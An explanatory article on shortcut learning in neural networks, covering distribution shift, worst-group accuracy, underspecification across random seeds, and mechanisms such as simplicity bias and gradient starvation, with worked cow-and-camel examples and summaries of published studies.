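# Shortcut features and the behaviour of learned systems outside their training distribution

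## Intended features, shortcuts and distribution shift

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples, without anyone writing rules for the task. For a program that recognises cows, a training procedure adjusts the program, usually a neural network, until its answers match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The procedure checks only the answers, not how the program reaches them. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers call a feature used in place of the intended one a shortcut. Parts of the problem are also called dataset bias, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, though these terms are not all exact synonyms.

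### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate most of the problem with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They generated 4,000 pictures, each with one white shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Half showed a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. After five passes through these pictures, a small fully connected network (three layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before) classified all of them correctly, and it had no trouble with new pictures made the same way. When the shapes could appear anywhere on the canvas, the network classified 51.0% of 2,000 pictures correctly, which is about chance level.

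The network had learned where the shapes were and not what they were. It was not guessing, though. Once position is random, half the stars land in a quarter that held stars during training, so a rule that goes strictly by quarter will be right about half the time. (Putting every star in the moons' quarters would presumably have brought the score close to zero.)

A trained model's decision rule is the mapping it implements from input to output. A feature is any property of the input that a rule can depend on, such as shape, position or the number of white pixels. Shape was the intended feature here, the one the designers wanted the network to use. Position was a shortcut feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not in all conditions of use.

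The network arrived at its rule by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train. The training set is a list of n inputs xᵢ with their correct answers yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong an output is. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average loss small:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Neither shape nor position appears in this expression, so any rule that gets the 4,000 answers right with high confidence makes it small. *Shortcuts*, a plainer account of the same work by three of the researchers in The Gradient, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one feature over the other. That seems too strong for this network. The sign of the difference between the total brightness of two opposite quarters of the canvas and that of the other two separates every star from every moon in the training set. A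 single unit of a fully connected network computes this kind of weighted sum of pixels, apart from a threshold, whereas recognising a star wherever it lies takes much more computation. The general preference for easily computed features is called simplicity bias.

A second network in the same paper supports this. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of the picture, and it then averaged the results over the whole canvas, which discards most information about position. It trained on the same 4,000 pictures and scored 100% both on them and on the pictures with random positions. So the data alone did not determine which feature a network learned, and the network's design at least helped to determine it. Preferences for one feature over another, which come from the architecture, the optimiser and the starting values of the parameters, are part of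 a model's inductive bias.

### Which rules pass which tests

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four classes, each inside the one before. The first contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever some pixel is white. The second contains the rules that classify the training set correctly. Some of these overfit. For example, a list of the 4,000 training pictures with their labels classifies all of those pictures correctly but does not help with new ones. To exclude such rules, researchers set aside a random part of the data before training and test the model on it. This part is called an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test set because its examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

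A smaller class of rules also passes the i.i.d. test. This class includes both shortcuts and the intended solution, which forms the innermost class. Telling shortcuts from the intended solution requires out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution than the training data. In the stars and moons example, the rules perform as follows.

| Decision rule | Training set | I.i.d. test | OOD test, random position | OOD test, random size |
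|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the picture up in a list | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels (moons are smaller) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

An OOD test can detect only rules that depend on the features it varies. The convolutional network scored perfectly on a test that randomised position but not size, and a network that counted white pixels would have scored just as well. Averaging over the canvas makes such counting easy. The result therefore rules out reliance on position but does not establish that the network relies on shape.

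Geirhos and colleagues say that a test on unfamiliar data should have a clear distribution shift, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. White noise is out of distribution for a network trained only on photographs, but it is unsuitable as a test because there is no right answer to compare the network's output with.

Psychologists had already encountered this problem in animals. In the early 1900s, a horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In tests by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, the horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. Hans had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and face. Geirhos and colleagues also describe laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but had in fact smelled the paint on its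 walls. Their source is a personal communication to one of them, so the rat case is an anecdote, unlike the well-documented case of Clever Hans.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Let P be the distribution that produced the training data and Q the distribution of the data the model receives in use. Any difference between P(x, y) and Q(x, y), where x is the input and y is the right answer, is a distribution shift. A joint distribution can be factored as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and the usual names for types of shift depend on which factor changes.

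- Covariate shift: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y|x) = P(y|x). An animal classifier that learned from pictures of farms goes to work on pictures of beaches. Cows have become rarer against grass, but a picture of a cow is still a picture of a cow.
- Label shift: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x|y) = P(x|y). In an epidemic the share of chest X-rays with pneumonia rises from, say, 5% to 20%, and the disease looks the same on each of them as before.
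- Concept shift: Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x). In a recession, borrowers default more often than borrowers with the same income and savings did in the boom years that supplied the training data.

The stars-and-moons test is a covariate shift. A star keeps its label wherever it appears, so Q(y|x) = P(y|x), and only the distribution of pictures has changed. A covariate shift does no harm to a rule that is right on every possible picture, but training constrains the rule only on pictures that P produces, and P never produced a star in the top left. Training therefore left the network's output for such pictures undetermined, which is an instance of underspecification.

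We can also describe the same test by position alone. A shape in the top right was a star with probability 1 in training, but with probability 1/2 in the test. The apparent covariate shift is therefore a concept shift for a rule that uses only position, because the relationship between position and shape has changed. Whether a shift is called a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on the choice of input variables, and a model may in effect use far fewer variables than its designers gave it.

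Although these definitions are clear, shifts can be hard to notice in practice. One check that Geirhos and colleagues mention is to train a separate classifier to tell old samples from new ones. If it succeeds, the distribution has shifted, but this does not show whether the shift affects anything the deployed model relies on.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

In the toy data, position always predicted the class. Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, which researchers can use to measure a model's reliance on a shortcut within the original data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose by combining bird photographs with backgrounds from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land.

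A group is a combination of a class and a value of the shortcut feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The table shows the accuracy in each group for a rule that classifies images by background alone.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 100% | 0% |
| Landbird | 0% | 100% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies, here 0%. Average accuracy can still be high because the exceptions are few. Waterbirds on land are the smallest group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. A model that misclassified all of these images and got everything else right would score 98.8% on data with the same mix.

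A real network does not behave quite like the background rule. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% in the worst group. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict hair colour and the correlated attribute was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The same kind of network scored 100% in every group of the Waterbirds training images, so it had fitted the exceptional birds too, but what it learned from them did not generalize well enough to new birds of the same kind.

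Worst-group accuracy is, up to sampling error, a lower bound on accuracy under any distribution shift that changes only the proportions of the groups. If group g makes up a share q(g) of the new data, accuracy is the weighted average Σ q(g)·acc(g), which cannot fall below the smallest acc(g). The bound does not cover a shift inside a group, such as a new species of landbird. The measure also requires somebody to think of the background and label it, so a model can do well in all four groups and still depend on a cue that nobody has labelled.

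### What counts as unintended

In Waterbirds, the bird matters and the background does not because of the task the designers chose. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, point out that someone might want to classify the same pictures by habitat. The background would then be the relevant feature, and a model that relied on beaks and feet would be taking the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues likewise concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

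Steinmann and colleagues define a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where the designers regard some of the features as relevant. They call a correlation between the target and any other input feature spurious. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, and relying on one is also called "Clever Hans behaviour". Because spurious correlations depend on the data and the task, not on the model, a dataset can be full of them while some model trained on it takes no shortcut.

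The same survey classifies spurious correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is world-induced. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would also predict the class, but only because of how the pictures were collected, so that correlation is sampling-induced. More careful collection can remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water, which would appear even in an entirely faithful sample of the world.

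In the older, statistical sense, a correlation is "spurious" if it does not come from one variable causing the other. It may be due to chance or to a common cause, known as a confounder. (Some machine-learning papers use "confounder" to mean the shortcut feature, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against.) Whether a feature is causal does not determine whether it is intended. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so neither causes the other, yet the brightness of the night sky could be quite a good feature for predicting the tide. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past human decisions, and the tool became biased towards men. If those decisions had favoured men, an applicant's sex was among the real causes of the labels, but an employer still should not want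 the tool to use it.

Machine-learning researchers call correlations "spurious" for several reasons, but rarely because they are not causal. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers by how they explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation, and only 12 (4%) used causal terms. The most common complaint, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data; 36% called it irrelevant to the task, 28% harmful, and 18% unlike what a human would use. A paper could count under several headings, and the coding involved judgement, but the gap between 4% and 44% is too wide for that to matter much. The complaints can conflict. Most nurses in the world are women, so a correlation between nursing and women will generalise to new data, but people may still object to an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman.

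Purely statistical definitions have had trouble with the simplest case. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that a spurious attribute occur with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. Position in the stars-and-moons training set is an example, since no quarter of the canvas held both shapes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses conditional independence instead. Under its definition, a feature is spurious if, once the core feature is known, it carries further information about the answer in training but none in use. This works when the core feature is noisy. But the shape of a star determines the answer completely, so position adds no information even in training, and this definition doesn't count it as spurious either. According to *Deciphering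 Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still lacks a unified formal definition. Steinmann and colleagues' definition does cover the stars-and-moons case, but it takes the list of relevant features as given, and the people who set the task have to supply that list.

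## Why the training data do not settle which feature is learned

Designers who know which features they want can still end up with a model that uses others. A shortcut may carry information about the answer that the intended feature lacks, in which case a rule that uses the shortcut fits the training data better. Or the shortcut may duplicate the intended feature, in which case rules based on either one fit the data equally well. An invented example with cows and camels, simple enough to solve exactly, shows the difference between the two cases.

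### A shortcut that adds information

Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, and can read two cues from a photograph. The animal's shape points to the right answer in 90% of pictures (some animals are far away or half hidden). The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, points to the right answer in 95%. Within each class the two cues err independently of each other. In 1,000 training pictures we would expect these counts:

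| | Background right | Background wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 855 | 45 |
| Shape wrong | 95 | 5 |

Shape and background conflict in 140 pictures, and the background indicates the correct label in 95 of them, so a rule that follows shape in those pictures is less accurate than one that follows the background.

Log-odds give the same result in a form that extends to more cues. The log-odds of a cue are the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for background. Let s be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Because the cues are independent within each class, their log-odds add:

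log-odds of "cow" = 2.20·s + 2.94·b

A cow's shape on grass gives log-odds of 5.14 for "cow", a probability of 99.4%. A cow's shape on sand gives negative log-odds, a probability of 32%, so the best possible rule classifies the image as "camel". Shape changes the predicted probability but never the classification, so this rule is only as accurate as one that uses the background alone.

| Conditions | Best rule for the training data | Shape alone |
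|---|---|---|
| As in training | 95% | 90% |
| Background random | 50% | 90% |
| Background link reversed | 5% | 90% |

In the last row, the rule is also overconfident. When the cues agree, as they do in 14% of those pictures, it gives a probability of 99.4% to an answer that is wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Training worked as intended here, since ERM minimises average loss and no rule based on these two cues achieves a lower average loss than the learned rule. More pictures from the same source would only make the estimates of the weights, 2.20 and 2.94, more precise. Geirhos and colleagues similarly observe that real datasets still contain many shortcut opportunities after growing by orders of magnitude.

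Adding pictures from a different source could change which feature the best rule follows. If a share m of the training set had random backgrounds, the background would be right in 0.95(1 − m) + 0.5m of all pictures. This falls below shape's 90% once m exceeds one ninth, and the best rule then follows shape whenever the two conflict, provided nothing in a picture reveals its source. A shortcut can also do harm without being more reliable than the intended feature. Two independent background cues that are each right 80% of the time have log-odds of 1.39 each, or 2.77 together, so they outweigh shape whenever they agree.

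*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* reports a case that looks much like this. Its models used numerical features of an optimisation problem to predict how likely one search algorithm was to beat another. Both algorithms use only the order of the candidate solutions' scores, so stretching the scores without reordering them does not change the right prediction. A model with all the features reached an R² (roughly, the share of variance it explained) of 0.85 on the original test problems but only 0.23 on stretched ones. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both. The other features improved predictions on the original problems, so training favoured models that used them.

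### Two cues that always agree

Now suppose both cues are right in every training picture. Write y = +1 for a cow and y = −1 for a camel, so that s = b = y throughout. A classifier that computes w₁·s + w₂·b gives each training picture the score (w₁ + w₂)·y, so its loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The pairs (9, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 9) therefore have the same training loss and the same i.i.d. test loss. For a cow on sand, they give scores of 8, 0 and −8.

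With random backgrounds, half the pictures contain a conflict. The classifier with weights (9, 1) gets all the conflicts right and the one with (1, 9) gets none, so their accuracies are 100% and 50%. If the link reverses, they are 100% and 0%. A more flexible rule can have an accuracy in between, by using shape in some pictures and background in others. If it follows shape in a share q of conflicts, its accuracy is (1 + q)/2 with random backgrounds and q with reversed ones. Since the training set has no conflicts, rules with any value of q fit it equally well.

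More data from the same source would not help either, because those pictures would contain no conflicts between animal and background. A single correctly labelled cow on sand would count against the weights (1, 9). But a network with enough capacity might memorise that picture, much as the Waterbirds network fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land and still did poorly on new ones. In practice, which feature the network learns depends on how training moves through the possible weights, which the next section covers. The same ambiguity arises for agents when two goals would have earned the same reward throughout training.

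*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a task as underspecified when the training data cannot show which of two features is required, because both produce similar patterns in the data. Its method trains several models on one dataset so that each learns different predictive features. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, these models gave similar answers but relied on different visual features.

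Real tasks often fall between the two cases. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) defines an ε-optimal set as the set of all functions whose loss on a given distribution is at most ε. If the loss is the error rate, the set in the first example contains only background-following rules at ε = 5%, but it also includes the shape rule at ε = 10%. Designers who accept any model within five points of the best therefore leave the choice of feature open even in that example.

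### The conditional-independence definition

The two cases also make it possible to check the algorithm-selection paper's definition of a spurious feature. In symbols, with P for training and Q for use, it sets two conditions:

- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core)
- in use, Q(y | core, spurious) = Q(y | core)

In the first case, a cow's shape alone indicates a cow with 90% probability. A grass background raises this to 99.4% and a sand background lowers it to 32%, so the first condition holds. If backgrounds are random in use, the probability stays at 90% on either background, so the second condition holds too. If backgrounds are reversed in use, the second condition fails, because the background is still informative, but in the opposite direction. The definition therefore excludes the shift that does the most damage. Requiring only that the relationship differ between training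 and use would include it.

The second case fails the first condition, as the stars and moons did, because shape alone already settles the answer.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

If the training data leave the choice open, repeating the training with a trivial change might produce a different rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested this on a range of applications in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a machine-learning pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model, underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. D'Amour and Heller's summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), distinguishes underspecification from a structural mismatch between the training problem and the application.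 The first cow example is such a mismatch, and the second is underspecification.

The researchers trained models that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then compared the models on the standard test and on stress tests, each of which checks a property that matters in use.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, were trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs and performed practically the same on the standard test images. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to those test images. On some corruptions, the copies' accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images, and a copy's accuracy on one corruption poorly predicted its accuracy on another. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the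 random seed for fine-tuning changed.

In the second application, which was medical, ten models learned to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. In a stress test on pictures from a type of camera absent from training, the models differed more than their standard results suggested. Models for skin conditions likewise had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied from model to model. In language models derived from BERT, the seed affected how much predictions depended on links between gender and occupation.

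A wider spread on a stress test does not prove underspecification, because the spread could also arise from the test's difficulty, which leaves more room for models to differ, or from chance, which produces some differences on any finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that for standard training on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, the true error rates of different runs have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points. Most of the visible variation on those test sets came from independent errors on individual images. The same paper finds real variance between runs under distribution shift and leaves the reason for future work.

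### Repeats on newer models

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, repeated the test on a language model that transcribes speech. They fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, then tested it on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and on Common Voice, a different collection. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained four retinal graders on one dataset and tested them on another, a setup similar to the camera experiment. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports five runs of a network that outlines growths in images of the bowel. In all three studies, runs that gave nearly the same results on familiar data diverged on unfamiliar data.

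| Model | Runs | Measure of spread | Familiar data | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2 billion parameters | 6 | range of word error rate, points | 0.04 | 8.57 |
| Speech, 8 billion parameters | 3 | range of word error rate, points | 0.06 | 2.66 |
| Retinal grading | 4 | standard deviation of kappa (agreement with graders; 1 is perfect) | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| Polyp outlining | 5 | standard deviation of Dice score (overlap; 1 is perfect) | 0.005–0.006 | 0.014–0.020 |

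The speech experiment also tested whether difficulty or chance could explain the variation between seeds. Relative to the average error rate, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty explains part of the increase but not most of it. To check for chance effects from sampling, the researchers enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances. This reduced the sampling uncertainty ninefold but barely changed the spread between seeds.

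All six speech models started from identical weights, so they differed mainly in the order of their training examples and in dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). With dropout disabled, 78% of the spread in the study's main fairness measure remained. Validation on familiar data would not have identified the best model, because the model with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice.

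The effect of extra data is harder to interpret. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, the spread between seeds grew by a factor of 1.37. Adding another 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced it on most measures. This fits the arithmetic in the cow example, where only adding a new source of data helps. But the last step increased both the amount and the variety of data, and a separate comparison meant to distinguish their effects was inconclusive.

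By contrast, *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks built from shifts that occur in practice, found that results varied only slightly more between runs on shifted data than on familiar data. The average standard deviation was 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on familiar data, after leaving out two datasets with small test groups. Each dataset has several training domains and an OOD validation set for choosing among models, and the paper suggests that this may be why the gap is so small. If so, the result is stronger evidence that these measures reduce underspecification than that the problem is rare.

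### What differences between seeds can reveal

Disagreement between seeds is evidence of underspecification, but agreement is weak evidence that a model uses the intended feature. In the first cow example every well-trained copy would follow the background, and all would fail together. The same can happen with two perfect cues if training always breaks the tie in one direction. The retinal graders show a common failure as well as a spread. Their average kappa fell from 0.882 to 0.410, a drop far larger than the differences between them. (The two datasets also used different grading protocols, so changed labels may explain some of it.)

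Changing only the last stage of training may also hide some of the possible variation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models, which score a language model's outputs by how well people would like them. The models had similar accuracy in distribution but diverged outside it. Pairs agreed substantially less when their pretraining, the long first stage on general text, had used different random seeds. An experiment that repeatedly fine-tunes one pretrained model, as the speech study did, cannot measure the variation that comes from pretraining.

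Seed variation also weakens claims that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models, adding the variance between seeds to the usual sampling variance. Only the sampling variance shrinks as the test set grows. If each method has a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below √2, or about 1.4, points. They conclude that a claim of superiority based on a lead of around one point is likely to be false on a test set of any size. However, the one-point standard deviation came from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, so it may include some sampling variance, which the simulation would then count twice. Sanchez and colleagues also expect the variability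 to be lower on large test sets.

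## Why gradient descent favours the simpler feature

When two cues agree in every training picture, as shape and background did in the second cow example, both fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which one the network uses. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. A feature that quickly lowers the loss gains weight early, which changes all the later gradients.

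### Simple and complex features in one dataset

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as that feature allows. In the paper's linear feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes occupy five alternating intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds.

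Each example in their main dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, any one of which was enough to determine the class. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled them by giving each example the feature value of another, randomly chosen example. This breaks a feature's link to the class but preserves its overall distribution. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 slab features together left their predictions intact and barely changed their output scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide fully connected network still did with 249 slab features and one linear feature. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the slab features were not too hard to learn.

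An image version paired handwritten zeros with colour photographs of cars, and handwritten ones with photographs of trucks. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

In a further experiment, the simpler, linear feature was right in only 95% of examples, while each of the 7-slab features was still right in all of them. Networks trained on the slabs alone scored 100% on test data. Networks trained with the linear feature as well scored about 95%, and fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that feature. These networks also fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they must have memorised many of the ones the linear feature got wrong. Their reliance on the linear feature lowered accuracy even on data from the training distribution, and a search over learning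 rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did not remove that reliance.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Gradient descent gives the linear feature a weight roughly √d times that of a 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. But they built their features by hand, and photographs do not come divided into features with a known number of slabs. They hypothesised that real shortcuts are simple in this sense, but did not show it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the reliance on such semi-synthetic data to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature, and supply one for networks with one hidden layer. Ignoring the complex feature completely is also more extreme than what happened on Waterbirds, where the network still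 classified 60% of the worst group correctly.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proposes a mechanism for this indifference. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Let f(x) be the network's output score and y the right answer, +1 or −1. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive if the network is right, and it grows with confidence. The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient for any parameter w is

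∂loss/∂w = −[1/(1 + eᵐ)] · y · ∂f/∂w

The factor in brackets is the probability the network gives to the wrong answer, and it is the same for every parameter. At a margin of 0 it is 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Once a shortcut has brought an example to a margin of 5, that example contributes very little gradient to any parameter, including the weights that would pick up the intended feature.

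The cow example shows how this can settle a tie. Suppose both cues are always right, but the background enters the classifier as a larger number than shape, with b = ±3 and s = ±1. The score is w₁·s + w₂·b, and both weights start at zero. Each step raises w₂ three times as much as w₁, and each unit of w₂ counts three times as much in the score, so the background always contributes nine times as much as shape. When the margin reaches 10, shape supplies 1 and background 9. This is the last of the three classifiers in the earlier example, which gets every cow on sand wrong.

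When the margin is 5, shape contributes only 0.5 of it. In a classifier with no background cue, that 0.5 would be the whole margin, and the bracketed factor would be 0.38, 56 times larger than it is here. The classifier learns shape slowly because the background already supplies most of the margin.

Pezeshki and colleagues make this precise for very wide networks, whose output is nearly a linear function of their parameters throughout training. They say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the training examples mix the two slightly. They also show the effect in a small ordinary network that classifies points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the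 points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network stopped using the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not bring the curve back, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. This penalty keeps margins small, so the bracketed factor stays large, which makes the result decent evidence for the proposed cause.

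Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. Standard training scored 23.7% when the link between colour and label reversed, against 73.0% for a network that saw only grey digits and 68.4% with the output penalty. But the researchers had made 25% of the labels wrong on purpose, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time, while colour predicted it in 80% to 90% of the training images. The best rule for those data follows colour, for the reason given in the first cow example, and starvation is not needed to explain the failure. (They also tuned the methods with access to the test conditions, as they acknowledge.)

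Gradient starvation can help prevent overfitting when the dominant feature still works on new data. It does harm when that feature no longer works, as when a network trains on a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Once the network has learned to read the arrows, learning chess would barely reduce its loss, even though the book contains the information it would need.

### Shortcuts that are neither simpler nor perfect

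The explanations so far depend on the intended feature being more complex than the shortcut, as in simplicity bias, or imperfect, as in the first cow example. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes tasks where neither condition holds. The intended feature determines the class completely, a linear boundary is enough to use it, and the shortcut is right only most of the time. Linear classifiers still relied on the shortcut. One such task combined handwritten digits with an added two-valued feature. The stronger the link between the added feature and the class in training, the lower the accuracy when that link was reversed.

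Nagarajan and colleagues call one cause a geometric skew. If a linear classifier can separate its training data, long training with the logistic loss moves it towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1. Fitting more examples requires larger weights. They observed this on two image collections and assume it in their argument, and they suspect it happens because larger samples contain harder examples. A classifier that uses only the intended feature has to fit the whole training set with it. A classifier that uses the shortcut to fit the majority, and the intended feature mainly to fit the minority, needs smaller weights overall when there are few minority examples.

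Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority with the intended feature alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything that way. For a shortcut with values ±1, the weight w on the shortcut satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

Reversing the shortcut lowers an example's margin by 2w. An example with a margin of exactly 1 is therefore misclassified when w exceeds 0.5, and the lower bound guarantees that w exceeds 0.5 when r is below 1/16. When r is 0.9, w is at most 0.11, so reversal lowers the margin by at most 0.22.

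The other cause, a statistical skew, arises because training stops before the skew has disappeared. Suppose shape always predicts the label correctly and background does so in 95% of pictures, with both features taking values ±1. The max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. But the first gradient step moves the background's weight 0.9 times as far as shape's, because 95% of the pictures push it up and 5% push it down. Later steps reduce the background's weight relative to shape's, but slowly, because the gradients have become tiny. With the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, which behaves much like the logistic loss, the background's weight levels off at ½·ln(0.95/0.05), or 1.47, while shape's weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. Bringing the background from 20% of shape's weight down to 10% takes about 1,600 times as much training. Shape outweighs the background throughout,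 so this toy classifier makes no mistakes. The leftover weight does harm when something else has already reduced the margin, or when the shortcut takes a larger value than it did in training.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of images in which the shortcut agreed and disagreed with the class, then duplicated the agreeing images until the ratio was 10 to 1. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, but the networks still became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. For linear models on these easy tasks, the theory also guarantees that a model trained on data with neither skew does not rely on the shortcut. The researchers do not extend that guarantee to deep networks on harder tasks, where they expect other failures as well.

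### Predictivity and availability

In the calculation with b = ±3, the background was easier to use than shape, though it predicted the class no better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties availability and predictivity. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it indicates the right class. Its availability is whatever makes a network use it more than its predictivity warrants.

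Their synthetic data contained a core feature with 90% predictivity and a shortcut whose predictivity they varied. They could make the shortcut more available by amplifying it, or make the core feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers. Some use of an informative shortcut is optimal, as in the first cow example, so they compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier for the same data. They called the excess reliance "shortcut bias".

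When two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias towards the shortcut increased with network depth when the shortcut had 85% predictivity and was amplified 64 times relative to the core feature. Linear models showed little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise) was enough to produce it.

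In the cow calculation, both cues were perfect, so countless weightings fitted the data, and the linear classifier favoured the larger cue. Hermann and colleagues' features are noisy, however, so only one weighting is best. A linear model can reach it even if one input is 64 times larger, by making that input's weight 64 times smaller. In their theoretical analysis, two-layer ReLU networks show availability bias and linear networks do not. The proof assumes very wide networks and data with little variance, so it does not establish their claim that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures.

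They repeated the test on images containing a circle and a square, each coloured according to the value of one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, over-relied on the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if its colour was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may partly explain why networks use them.

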